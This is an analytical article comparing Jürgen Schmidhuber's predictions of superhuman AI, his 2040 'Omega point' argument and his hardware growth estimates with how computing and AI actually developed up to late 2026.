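# Jürgen Schmidhuber's predictions of superhuman AI, compared with what happened

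## What has Schmidhuber predicted, and when?

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist born in 1963, has long told audiences that AI smarter than people will arrive within a few decades, or within his own lifetime. His best-known work is Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM), a neural network that learns from long sequences such as speech and text. He has directed IDSIA, an AI research institute in Lugano, Switzerland, since 1995, and has also led the AI Initiative at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia since 2021. In September 2026 he became chief scientific advisor of the Tokyo company Sakana AI while keeping his other posts, according to Sakana AI's *The Next Frontier* (2026).

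Schmidhuber's forecast is tied to a personal plan. In his 2017 Scientific American essay *Falling Walls*, he recalls deciding as a boy to build a self-improving AI that would become much smarter than he was, so that he could retire and leave it the problems he could not solve. The speaker's biography for *Invited Talk # 1* (2026) at ICLR, a machine learning conference, dates the plan to age 15, or about 1978. His view of intelligence made the plan look feasible. In BCG's interview *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, from about 2017, he said he had believed since the 1970s and 80s that the essence of intelligence fits into a very short program, perhaps ten lines of pseudocode, and that "we are rather close to the final solution". Somebody who believes this will expect to wait mostly for cheaper computers. He is also forecasting the success of his own life's work, which is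 a reason for some caution.

### The machines he has in mind

Schmidhuber's forecasts assume that AI will use neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units, loosely modelled on the brain. Each connection has a strength, a number that sets how much one unit influences another. The strengths start out random, so the output is useless at first. A training procedure compares the output with the desired one, calculates how each strength contributed to the difference, and adjusts all of them slightly to reduce it. In *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), an interview with the Indian newspaper The Hindu, Schmidhuber gives the example of a network that learns to translate Polish this way.

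In the simplest networks, signals run only from input to output, which suits a single picture or board position. A recurrent neural network (RNN) adds feedback connections, so at every step it takes in the next piece of a sequence together with its own previous state. This gives it a memory, but early RNNs had trouble learning to use it over long sequences. For a network to learn that the first word of a passage matters for the last, the training signal has to travel back through every step in between, and each step multiplies it by some factor. If that factor is 0.9, less than one part in 30,000 of the signal remains after 100 steps. Schmidhuber's student Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem in a 1991 thesis, and the two published the LSTM as a remedy in 1997.

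An LSTM contains memory cells. In the version that later became standard, the content of a cell at step t is

c(t) = f(t) · c(t−1) + i(t) · g(t)

Here g(t) is new information, and f(t) and i(t) are "gates", numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes. f(t) sets how much of the old content stays, and i(t) sets how much of the new information comes in. When f(t) is close to 1, both the old content and the training signal pass through hundreds of steps almost intact. According to Schmidhuber in Scientific American, LSTMs handled speech recognition on over two billion Android phones by 2017.

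An RNN still has to read step by step. The transformer, introduced in 2017, relates all parts of a text to one another directly, so training can run in parallel on many chips. Today's large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, are very large transformers. Developers train them first to predict text, then to follow instructions and carry out tasks. LLMs persuaded much of the public that AI might soon rival people, but their design differs from the one Schmidhuber was promoting in 2017, although he traces the transformer's principles to a network he built in 1991.

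### The early forecasts are recollections

In The Nomad Magazine's *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, from about 2023, Schmidhuber said he had been predicting since the 1970s that something smarter than himself "could happen within my lifetime", while many of his colleagues expected it to take far longer, perhaps millennia. In *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a talk to a general audience, he recalled that he told his mother in the seventies and she said he was crazy. He told his fellow students in the eighties, and they said the same, and that nobody could build such a thing within his lifetime.

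No dated forecast of his from before 2003 has turned up to compare with these memories, though an old talk or paper may contain one. His technical work from those years does survive. *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (Schmidhuber, 2026) describes his diploma thesis, in which a program evolves better methods of evolving programs, with further levels stacked on top, and a 1994 design for a learning machine that can modify the way it modifies itself. This work is good evidence that he was pursuing self-improving machines when few others were, but it doesn't show that he had a timeline. Saying that something "could happen" is also a weak forecast, since it stays true even if nothing happens.

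His argument for a particular year, from ever shorter gaps between historic breakthroughs that run out around 2040, came only in the 2000s.

### "A few decades"

Schmidhuber has repeatedly used the phrase "a few decades" in his predictions since about 2010. In an interview with Sander Olson from around that year, he said he would be "quite surprised" if superintelligence took longer than that, but added, "I've been wrong before."

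Schmidhuber made a stronger claim in 2011, when a user of the web forum LessWrong emailed AI researchers a set of questions and published the answers. One question in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* was how probable it was that an AI at or below human level would "self-modify its way up to massive superhuman intelligence" within hours or days. Schmidhuber replied "High for the next few decades", mostly because some of his own group's work seemed "almost there". He answered a question about speed with a time period, so his meaning is not certain. The natural reading is that he thought such a jump would probably happen at some point in those decades, which is much bolder than expecting AI to pass people gradually over the same time. He gave no number. He had just replied "Low for the next few months" when asked whether badly made AI might wipe people out, so he may not have intended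 every answer as a careful estimate.

His reason for "almost there" was largely mathematical. His Gödel machine of 2003 is a design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. It can start from a method by Marcus Hutter that solves any well-defined problem almost as fast as the fastest program that provably solves it. The method's running time is that program's time multiplied by a factor barely above 1, plus a constant that depends on the kind of problem but not on the size of the case, so the constant hardly matters for big enough cases. Schmidhuber concluded that the blueprint for a universal AI already existed and that practical versions might come "soon", on hardware roughly comparable to one human brain.

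A reader commenting below the interview pointed out that a constant can be hopelessly large. Searching by brute force for the best program under a megabyte involves numbers like 2 to the power of a million, and no computer will ever count that far. So the work was almost complete as a theorem, but the 2011 forecast also depended on turning the theorem into a machine, and Schmidhuber gave no schedule for that step.

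About half of his recorded predictions come from 2017. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) reports that, at a United Nations summit in Geneva that June, he said he had "no doubt" that AI comparable to human intelligence would come within the next few decades and superhuman AI very soon afterwards. He also said that "no one can say exactly when". This forecast is his clearest because it separates human-level from superhuman AI and places the two close together in time.

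Schmidhuber has also predicted that AI will reach the level of an animal before that of a human. In April 2017 he said in Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI* that AI had not yet reached the level of a crow or a monkey. He thought this would take another few years, though he would not commit to exactly five, and he did not expect it to take "many decades". In his Scientific American essay he wrote that human-level AI may follow "soon after" monkey-level AI. Speaking at the WIRED2016 conference, which Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s* covered, he remarked that the last stretch of evolution to human intelligence took just a few million years, "and computers are faster". On this reasoning, most of the work lies in reaching monkey-level AI. The argument depends on engineers finding the same steps hard that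 evolution found slow, and he offers no separate support for that.

He was vaguer on other occasions. In the BCG interview, AIs become much smarter than humans merely "in the long run".

### What the press made of it

The Hindu's interview is an example of how Schmidhuber's predictions become more definite in print. The interviewer asked whether there was a date by which machines could "rule us". Schmidhuber answered that he would be "very surprised" if there were no AIs smarter than people "within a few decades". In the line under the headline, he "prophesies" that such machines "will emerge in the next two decades". An editor turned his expectation into a prophecy and took the shortest plausible reading of "a few decades". Judging Schmidhuber by that line would hold him to a deadline at the end of 2037, which he never gave.

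Futurism's headline is further off. On stage, Schmidhuber predicted trillions of self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt in 2050, with AI colonising the galaxy "a few million years later". The headline dates the colonisation of the galaxy to the 2050s, a few million years earlier than he did.

The best-known date attached to Schmidhuber, 2050 for AI surpassing human intelligence, comes from the standfirst (the summary line that editors put below a headline) of an April 2017 Guardian interview. Axios repeated it as a paraphrase, and none of the words it quotes from him include the year. Still, the paraphrase seems fair. A few months earlier, he had himself made the wilder prediction that there would be trillions of robot factories in the asteroid belt by 2050, and it is hard to see how they could be run unless AI had surpassed humans by then.

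His figures for the remote future are loose. His estimate of how long AI will need to fill the galaxy was a few million years in the 2016 talk, "a couple of million" in the Guardian interview, and a few hundred thousand by that June.

### Since ChatGPT

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 led many researchers to think that AI might soon match people in all areas. Schmidhuber noted this with some satisfaction in the 2024 talk, where an audience member asked him when AI would overtake human intelligence. He pointed out that it already had in multiplication long ago, in chess in 1997, and in traffic sign recognition in 2011, with a network from his own lab. Of an AI that is superhuman at basically everything, he said, "That can still take months, if not years."

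This probably shouldn't be taken literally, though if it were, it would be the shortest timeline he has ever given. "Can still take" gives a minimum but no maximum, and the line is as deadpan as his 2011 answer about the next few months. Earlier in the same talk, he had told a twelve-year-old that no robot could do what a boy his age does with a football, and that machines would learn physical skills later. He therefore doesn't seem to have expected machines to outclass him at everything by 2026.

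Schmidhuber's statements from 2026 make sweeping predictions about AI, mostly without dates. The abstract in FIAS's *Special Lecture* (2026), for a talk in Frankfurt in March, calls everything so far in AI "nothing compared to what's going to come" and predicts self-replicating machine civilisations. AI4I's *IAS #04/2026 LECTIO MAGISTRALIS* (2026), for a lecture in Turin a week later, predicts that these civilisations will shape the solar system and then the cosmos. Neither abstract gives a date for these predictions.

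Schmidhuber is less enthusiastic about current systems than many of his colleagues. The show notes for *Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2026), a June episode of the podcast The Information Bottleneck, summarise his view that LLMs are very good at prediction, which is half the problem, and that the other half is deciding how to act. There is still no robot that can do a plumber's job. On the Big Technology Podcast in July, he argued against the view of OpenAI's Greg Brockman that scaling up GPT models is enough. In his September 2026 note, he grants that self-improving software has become practical, but says full self-improvement will also require hardware that improves itself in the physical world.

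In 2017 Schmidhuber was predicting an AI "smarter than ourselves". By 2026 he was talking mainly about machines that can build and improve other machines. An AI that outthinks people at every desk job but can't do physical work might satisfy the earlier wording, but it would fall well short of the later one. He has never offered a test that would settle which he means.

### Which statements have a date

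The table lists Schmidhuber's predictions in chronological order. "A few decades" has no agreed length, so the last column uses 20 to 40 years.

| When | Where | His own words on timing | Paraphrase or headline | Falls due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c. 2010 | Sander Olson interview | "quite surprised" if it takes more than a few decades | | 2030–2050 |
| 2011 | *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* | "High for the next few decades" (a jump within hours or days) | | 2031–2051 |
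| 2016 | Futurism, on his WIRED talk | Trillions of robot factories in the asteroid belt "in 2050" | AI colonises the galaxy "by the 2050s" | 2050 |
| April 2017 | Axios, on the Guardian interview | "We aren't that many years away" (animal-like AI) | AI surpasses people "by the year 2050" | 2050, by the paraphrase |
| April 2017 | Deutsche Telekom | "another few years" (monkey-level AI) | | Roughly now |
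| June 2017 | TelecomTV | "within the next few decades"; superhuman "very soon after that" | | 2037–2057 |
| 2017 | Scientific American | Human-level AI "soon after" monkey-level AI | | No date |
| c. 2017 | BCG | "In the long run" | | No date |
| Dec. 2017 | The Hindu | "within a few decades" | "in the next two decades" | 2037–2057; by the paraphrase, 2037 |
| c. 2023 | The Nomad Magazine | "could happen within my lifetime" | | His lifetime |
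| Nov. 2024 | Schmidhuber, talk | "months, if not years" | | No date |

The robot factories prediction is the firmest, because it has a single year and an object that a telescope could look for. The "few decades" statements can also be checked, within wide margins, and they agree with one another better than their loose wording suggests. If superhuman AI arrives by 2050, the Guardian's paraphrase will be right, and so will all of these statements except perhaps the 2011 answer, which also requires an AI to improve itself to that level within hours or days. Schmidhuber would be 87 in 2050, so a deadline of his lifetime fits reasonably well too. "By about 2050" is therefore a fair summary of his forecast, which in December 2026 still has 24 years to run.

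Predictions dated "in the long run" or "months, if not years" can't be scored because they can never be proved wrong. The step from monkey-level to human-level AI has no date of its own, because it is counted from whenever someone builds the monkey-level AI. Only the prediction of monkey-level AI is already coming due, since Schmidhuber gave it a few years and nine have passed.

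## Why 2040, and has computing grown as he expected?

Schmidhuber gets the year 2040 from the spacing of past breakthroughs. He first did so in *The New AI* (2003), where he called the exercise a "very naive and speculative guess driven by wishful thinking". The full argument is in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, a book chapter that he wrote in 2006 and Springer published in 2007. It has five premises:

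1. Computing has seen four great breakthroughs. Wilhelm Schickard built the first mechanical calculator in 1623, Charles Babbage conceived the programmable computer from about 1834, Kurt Gödel founded theoretical computer science in 1931, and Tim Berners-Lee created the World Wide Web in 1990.
2. The gaps between them roughly halve, from two centuries to one century to half a century.
3. The halving will continue.
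4. Computers become about 1,000 times faster per decade. Some will match a human brain in raw speed by 2015, and single machines will approach all human brains combined between 2030 and 2040.
5. Theory and software will keep up with the hardware.

The first three premises give the date. The gap after 1990 should be 25 years, so the next breakthrough is due in 2015, and the gaps after that are 12.5 years, 6.25 years and so on. This endless series adds up to 50 years, which leads to 2040. Schmidhuber calls that moment the Omega point, or Ω, a term he takes from the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin.

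Infinitely many breakthroughs can't happen in a finite time, so Ω needs interpretation. Schmidhuber writes in his *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) that time won't stop in 2040, and that "maybe it's just human-dominated history that will end". The dates alone don't imply this, because superhuman AI enters the argument only with the premises about hardware and software.

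### How firmly the dates point to 2040

The year depends heavily on rounding. If the last gap was d years and each new gap is r times the one before, the remaining gaps add up to d · r / (1 − r). Schmidhuber's round numbers, d = 50 and r = 1/2, give 50 years. The actual gaps are 211, 97 and 59 years, so d is 59 and r is 59/97, or about 0.61. The remaining gaps then add up to 92 years, which moves Ω from 2040 to 2082.

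Schmidhuber's third breakthrough also includes Konrad Zuse's first working program-controlled computer, finished in 1941. Dating the breakthrough to Zuse instead of Gödel makes the last two gaps 107 and 49 years and moves Ω half a century earlier, to 2031.

He supports the date with a much longer list, in which the intervals between major events in human history also halve. Its unit is a long human lifetime of 80 years, and it starts 2^9 lifetimes (40,960 years) before Ω, when modern humans began to spread out from Africa. Some entries fit well. Counting back 2^6 lifetimes from 2040 gives about 3080 BC, close to the invention of writing, and 2^5 lifetimes gives about 520 BC, close to the birth of Athenian democracy.

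Other entries fit because they include so many events. Schmidhuber's entry for 1400, which is 2^3 lifetimes before Ω, covers the Mongol Empire, guns, Chinese and European voyages, the Renaissance, Western printing, the Reformation and the start of the Scientific Revolution. He allows an error of "not much more than 10 percent", which here means 1336 to 1464. The Mongol Empire was at its largest in the late 1200s and the Reformation began in 1517, so both fall outside that range.

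The longer list also can't confirm 2040, because Schmidhuber starts by assuming that date. The early entries would fit almost any other year equally well. A 10 percent error on the start of agriculture is a thousand years, so that entry is as compatible with an Ω in 2540 as with one in 2040. Only the last few entries constrain the date, and their long-run importance is the hardest to judge.

### The Big Bang version

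In 2014 Schmidhuber extended the pattern to the whole history of the universe, starting from the Big Bang, 13.8 billion years ago, and repeatedly dividing that time by four. He still put Ω at "2040 or so". The first division gives about 3.5 billion years before Ω, when life appeared on Earth, and the third gives about 220 million years, when mammals appeared. The fourteenth gives 50 years, or 1990, and the fifteenth gives 13 years, a date he rounds to 2030.

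The end date has stayed put, then, but much of what led up to it has changed:

| Event | 2006 list, years before Ω | 2022 list, years before Ω |
|---|---|---|
| Modern humans spread across the world | 40,960 | 50,000 |
| Agriculture and first settlements | 10,240 | 13,000 |
| Writing | 5,120 | No entry |
| Greek democracy and science | 2,560 | No entry |
| Guns | 640 | 800 |
| World Wide Web | 40 | 50 |
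| Next breakthrough after the Web | 20 | 13 |

With a 10 percent margin of error, the 2006 list puts the start of agriculture between 9,200 and 11,300 years before Ω, and the 2022 list puts it between 11,700 and 14,300. These ranges don't overlap, so at least one of the two fits must be wrong. Writing, which Schmidhuber had called the most important invention of recorded history, drops out because it falls between two steps. He also reports that he tried thirds, fifths and harmonic proportions before finding that only quarters worked. Someone who tries several ratios on a long list of candidate events will probably find one that fits, whether or not history has a pattern.

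### His own objections

Schmidhuber himself raised the best objections in the 2006 chapter. He imagines a historian in 1525 looking back on Western printing (around 1444), Columbus reaching America 48 years later, and the Reformation 24 years after that. The second gap is half the first, so by the same arithmetic history should have converged around 1540.

He also suggests why this keeps happening. People and history books may give equal space to ever longer periods as they go further back, for example one chapter each to the last 40 years, the 80 years before that, and the 160 before that. If someone lists the most important event from each chapter, the events will seem to come faster towards the present, even if important events have always come at a steady rate. The predicted end will then always be just ahead of whoever makes the list. It was 15 years ahead for the historian of 1525 and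 34 years ahead for Schmidhuber in 2006.

This makes a list of remembered highlights a poor way to measure how fast history is accelerating, and a very poor way to find the year the acceleration ends. History may still be accelerating, since technology clearly changes faster now than it did in the Stone Age.

The third objection is that Schmidhuber may be biased. He admits that he is very interested in witnessing Ω and notes that, since he was born in 1963, he "perhaps should not expect to live long past 2040". He says this may lead him to find patterns that fit his wishes and ignore others. He deserves credit for admitting this, but he has kept presenting the pattern in talks for years, usually with a similar warning.

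In a commentary printed with Schmidhuber (2012), an update of the chapter, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello complain that Schmidhuber picked advances to suit his own kind of AI, and that faster computers don't supply the right programs. Both points are fair. They chose IBM's quiz-playing system Watson as the greatest AI achievement of the new millennium, but that choice now looks much weaker than Schmidhuber's choice of neural networks.

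### What happened in 2015?

The breakthrough due in 2015 is the first real test of the pattern. Schmidhuber was confident beforehand, in *The New AI*, that the upheaval, "if any", would involve universal learning algorithms and a search through possible programs like that of his Gödel machine, but no breakthrough of that kind happened.

A more generous judge could accept any breakthrough, but then a hit was nearly guaranteed. Ten percent of the 25 years between 2015 and Ω is 2.5 years, so the window runs from mid-2012 to mid-2017. It includes the first great successes of deep learning in image recognition and, barely, the transformer of June 2017. Either might rank with the World Wide Web. But the five years from 2007 include the first iPhone, and the five years from 2018 include ChatGPT. Schmidhuber's 2022 list has no entry for 2015, because dividing by four skips it.

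### A thousandfold per decade, or a hundredfold?

The hardware premise is much easier to check. It is mostly about price-performance, or how much computing a fixed sum of money buys. In *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, a companion paper to the chapter, Schmidhuber wrote that hardware had been getting roughly 1,000 times faster per euro per decade, doubling every year. By 2012 he gave a range of 100-fold to 1,000-fold per decade. In InfoQ's *Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, an interview from 2016, he assumed 100-fold, or a doubling every 18 months.

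His latest figures support the lowest of these rates at best. In a September 2026 note, Schmidhuber says computing was about 10^8 times as expensive in 1987 as it is today, which means its price fell by a factor of about 110 per decade over 39 years. In the same note, he says computing in 1994 was only 100,000 times as expensive as today, which implies a factor of less than 40 per decade. Both can be true only if prices fell a thousandfold between 1987 and 1994, which is hard to believe, so these are rough numbers.

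Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, has better data for recent years. It estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. Over a decade, that would be a 54-fold increase, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 22 to 160. Over a longer period, from Nvidia's P100 chip of 2016 to its GB300 of 2025, computing per dollar grew about 37-fold, or about 55-fold per decade. These figures use peak speeds from specification sheets, so real gains may differ.

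Each decade, price-performance has recently grown by about half the factor Schmidhuber assumed in 2016, and about a twentieth of the factor he assumed in 2006. The 2016 assumption holds up fairly well. He expected computers to be 10,000 times faster at the same price by 2036, and at Epoch AI's rate they will reach that speed by about 2039.

The 2006 assumption matters more because it connects the hardware to Ω. Schmidhuber estimated that the supercomputers of 2006 had about 1% of the raw power of a human brain. If computing power grew 1,000-fold per decade, one machine would equal eight billion brains in about 2046, close enough to 2040 for this kind of argument. At 100-fold per decade, that would happen in about 2066. He lowered the growth rate but did not change the date of Ω. In the 2022 history, he says only that the trend should produce cheap computers this century with a thousand times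 the power of all human brains.

### The fastest machines

Supercomputer speed is a separate measure, because it can rise through bigger budgets as well as better value for money. The fastest machine of 2006, IBM's BlueGene/L, performed 2.8 × 10^14 operations per second on the standard benchmark. TOP500 (2026), the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, lists the Chinese machine LineShine first in June 2026, with 2.2 × 10^18. Speed therefore grew about 7,800 times in 20 years, or 89 times per decade. At Schmidhuber's 2006 rate, it would have grown a million times over the same 20 years.

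The average combines rapid growth until 2013 with much slower growth since. China's Tianhe-2 took first place in June 2013 with 3.4 × 10^16 operations per second, 120 times the speed BlueGene/L had reached seven years earlier. Growth at that pace amounts to more than 900-fold per decade, almost exactly what Schmidhuber had assumed. In the 13 years since, the record has risen only 65-fold, or about 25-fold per decade. The trend he saw in 2006 was real, but he was wrong to assume it would continue for another quarter of a century.

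### When does a computer match a brain?

Schmidhuber has given several dates for brain-level hardware, for different kinds of machine:

| Forecast from | Machine | Raw computing power | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 and 2006 | The fastest computers | One brain | 2015 |
| 2006 | "Many computers" | Substantially more than one brain | About 2020 |
| 2006 | Supercomputers | 10,000 brains | 2031 |
| 2006 | Cheap devices | Many brains | 2031 |
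| 2016 | A small portable device | About one brain | 2036 |
| 2022 | "Cheap AIs" (what "many predict") | One brain | About 2030 |

All of this depends on how much computing a brain does, which nobody knows. If BlueGene/L had 1% of a brain's computing power, then a brain performs about 2.8 × 10^16 operations per second. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), the futurist Ray Kurzweil thought 10^16 would be enough to reproduce what each brain region does, but simulating every connection between neurons would take 10^19. Joe Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a main range of 10^13 to 10^17, and thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. Schmidhuber's figure is towards the high end of Carlsmith's range, which makes his forecasts harder to meet.

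By that figure, the forecast for 2015 was right, since Tianhe-2 passed the equivalent of one brain in 2013. The forecast for 2020 was wrong, because only a handful of supercomputers had passed that level by then. By Carlsmith's figure of 10^15, however, a single server with a few AI chips would have been enough, and many such servers existed.

In an interview with Science in Poland from about 2017, Schmidhuber said that the code was making great progress but that sufficiently fast processors were still a few decades away. The fastest machine had already passed his 2006 estimate of the brain's computing power, so presumably either he was thinking of affordable computers by then or he had raised that estimate.

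### The forecasts for 2031

The prediction of 10,000 brains in one supercomputer was cautious by Schmidhuber's own standards. He assumed a millionfold speed-up over 25 years, whereas 1,000 times per decade would have given 32 million. The prediction still looks likely to fail on the standard benchmark. LineShine has about 78 brains' worth of computing by his measure, so the record would have to rise another 128-fold in five years, but at the pace since 2013 it would rise about fivefold.

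The answer changes if AI data centres count as supercomputers. The standard benchmark uses 64-bit numbers, but neural networks work well with 16 bits or fewer. At Epoch AI's average price for late 2025, 10,000 brains' worth of 16-bit computing costs about $3.2 billion in chips, and AI companies now spend more than that on single data centres. If these centres count, the forecast has already come true, but mainly because companies spent far more money and used less precise arithmetic, whereas Schmidhuber had predicted that computing would become cheap.

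Cheap devices with the power of many brains are therefore the better test, and Schmidhuber will probably be wrong about them. At the same late-2025 prices, the chips for one brain by his 2006 measure cost about $320,000. If price-performance keeps improving by 49% a year, they will still cost around $30,000 at the end of 2031. With Carlsmith's 10^15, one brain would cost about $1,000 by then, still too much for a cheap device to contain many. The cost falls to about $10, and the forecast succeeds, only if 10^13 is enough, which is the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

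Even these prices make the hardware look better than it is, because they cover only the chips' peak speed. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) notes that over the past three decades, peak speed has roughly tripled every two years, while the rate at which chips can fetch data from memory has grown only 1.6-fold every two years. At those rates, peak speed grows about 240-fold in ten years and memory speed about 10-fold. A program that moves a lot of data, as a brain simulation would, can therefore leave much of the raw computing power in Schmidhuber's forecasts idle.

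## Has AI developed along the path he described?

Schmidhuber expected software to keep up with hardware. His predictions about what AI would be able to do were more accurate than his predictions about how people would build it.

### General problem-solvers by 2031

In his 2006 paper on 75 years of AI, Schmidhuber predicted that by 2031 fairly general artificial problem-solvers would exceed "most if not all humans in many domains of commercial interest". He called this prediction "trivial" because so many experts would agree with it.

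*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a good test, a benchmark of 240 real projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026), a Chinese news report. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score is the share of projects that pass.

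The best AI agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 41.3% in November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Better models account for only part of the rise, because in the July round a second agent also inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction.

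With a success rate of 41.3%, AI still fails most of the projects. But the index compares AI with paid professionals, while Schmidhuber's forecast compares it with people in general, most of whom couldn't produce an architect's drawings. Two other sceptical results also compare AI with employees or experts rather than people in general. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asked whether Fable 5.2 is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and answered "almost".

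AI has gone well past the forecast in mathematics. A proof made with AI resolved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by the LessWrong user djbinder, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Pure mathematics has little commercial value, but it's hard to call a system with such results a narrow tool.

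The 2006 prediction has therefore come true, about five years early. Schmidhuber was less accurate about how it would happen. He expected the mathematical theory of universal AI to converge with practical learning algorithms, but LLMs came almost entirely from the practical side.

### Medical diagnosis

In a TEDxLakeComo talk from about 2017, transcribed on the subtitling site Amara, Schmidhuber said that "very soon" all medical diagnosis would be superhuman, and that it would also be mandatory because it would be so much better than doctors.

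His evidence was a 2012 contest in which his team's network looked for dangerous cells in images of breast tissue. He said it matched or beat "the best competitors". Those competitors were other computer programs, so the win didn't show that the network could beat a doctor. The contest also covered only one narrow task.

Much stronger evidence came in October 2026, when Microsoft published a study of its system MAI-DxO in *Science*. The system and a group of general physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system got 83% of very hard cases right, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

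Schmidhuber was therefore broadly right about ability, although it is generous to count nine years as "very soon". "All of medical diagnosis" is still too strong, because in a simulated case somebody has already examined the patient and written down the findings.

Schmidhuber was wrong about adoption. Doctors still make diagnoses, and no country appears to require them to use AI for diagnosis in general. He assumed that AI's diagnostic ability would lead to such a requirement, but regulators also want trials on real patients and clarity about who is liable for mistakes.

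### Small extensions of existing methods

Schmidhuber told InfoQ in March 2016 that existing methods, or "minor extensions" of them, would achieve many important superhuman feats, such as in medical diagnosis and in smartphones that understand their users better. He had good reason to be confident because his own methods were spreading quickly.

His group won three pattern recognition contests in 2009 using LSTMs, for handwriting in Arabic, Farsi and French. In 2011 and 2012 it used networks designed for images, rather than LSTMs, to win contests for Chinese handwriting, traffic signs, brain images and cancer cells.

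Speech was harder because the network receives a new slice of sound every ten milliseconds, but the training transcripts don't show which slice belongs to which letter. Alex Graves, Schmidhuber and two colleagues solved this in 2006 with connectionist temporal classification (CTC). At every step, the network gives a probability to each letter and to a blank. CTC merges repeated letters and then drops blanks, so many output sequences spell the same word. For example, with "-" as the blank, "cc-aa-t" and "c-a-ttt" both become "cat". CTC multiplies the probabilities along each sequence that spells the correct word, adds up the products, and trains the network to raise the total.

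In 2015 Google moved its voicemail service, Google Voice, to an LSTM and cut transcription errors by 49%. A year later it moved Google Translate to LSTMs too. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reported about 60% fewer errors than the previous system in a human comparison on simple sentences. By the time of the TEDx talk, Schmidhuber said, Facebook was using LSTMs for four billion translations a day, and LSTMs accounted for almost 30% of the computing that Google's data centres used to run trained networks.

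These products were much better than earlier software, but mostly not better than people. A clearer superhuman feat followed within days of the InfoQ interview, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Schmidhuber had just described AlphaGo as a combination of several traditional methods.

The prediction was right, at least for Go. How far it holds beyond Go depends on what counts as a minor extension. If the transformer counts as one, nearly everything AI has achieved since 2017 supports him, but he did not say how large a change could be and still count as minor.

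### Huge recurrent networks

In the same interview, Schmidhuber said he expected AI by 2036 to consist of huge RNNs on dedicated hardware. These networks would take in speech, text, video and other data at once and keep learning new skills on top of old ones.

The following year Google researchers published the transformer, which soon displaced the LSTM in language. One reason was speed of training, since an RNN has to read step by step. A transformer gives each word a query q, a key k and a value v, which are all lists of numbers. Leaving out a scaling factor, its output for word i is

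o(i) = Σ a(i, j) · v(j), where a(i, j) = exp(q(i) · k(j)) / Σ exp(q(i) · k(m))

Both sums run over the words the model may look at, labelled j in the first and m in the second. A word counts for more if its key matches the query well. None of this depends on the output for the previous word, so in training a chip can process all the words in a text at once. The model in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer, Parmar and colleagues, 2017) beat Google's LSTM system at English-to-German translation with about a seventh of the training computation.

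The other reason was memory. An LSTM has to fit everything it has read into a fixed number of cells, whereas a transformer keeps the keys and values of all the earlier words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and colleagues, 2020) found that LSTMs predicted words near the start of a passage as well as transformers did, but fell behind on later ones.

Schmidhuber's reply is that he had an early relative of the transformer in 1991. In his "fast weight programmers", which Schmidhuber describes again in his 2026 note on self-improvement, one network sets the connection strengths of another. At each step it adds the product of a value and a key to a table of strengths W:

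W(t) = W(t−1) + v(t) · k(t)ᵀ

Applying this table to a query gives Σ v(j) · (k(j) · q(t)), which is the transformer's sum with the dot product k(j) · q(t) in place of a(i, j).

The exponential that the 1991 network lacks matters in practice, though, because it lets a transformer pick out one relevant word among thousands. The 1991 network instead blends everything into one table. If the keys have 64 numbers each, the table can hold at most 64 items without mixing them up. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber discuss this limit in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021).

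The similarity between fast weights and the design that prevailed also does little to support his forecast. The title of his 1992 article presented fast weights as "an alternative to dynamic recurrent networks", yet in 2016 he still named recurrent networks as the future.

Recurrence has since partly returned because storing every earlier word takes a lot of memory. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Linear* (2025) describes a language model in which three out of four attention layers use a recurrent descendant of fast weights, which cuts the memory needed for long texts by up to 75%.

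The forecast isn't due until 2036. So far Schmidhuber has been right about the size of the networks, the dedicated chips and the mixture of data. He has been mostly wrong about the design. The continual learning he predicted is also largely missing, because developers usually fix a model's connection strengths before releasing it.

### Animals first, then humans

In 2016 Schmidhuber expected AI to match a small animal "within not so many years" and a human a few years or decades after that.

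In the TEDx talk, he argued that evolution took 3.5 billion years to produce a monkey and a few tens of millions more to produce humans. Technology evolves about a million times faster, he said, so going from monkey-level to human-level AI may take a few decades. But at the same rate, reaching monkey-level AI would take 3,500 years, and he expected it soon. The ratio can't be right for both steps, and he applied it only to the second, where the result was convenient for his argument.

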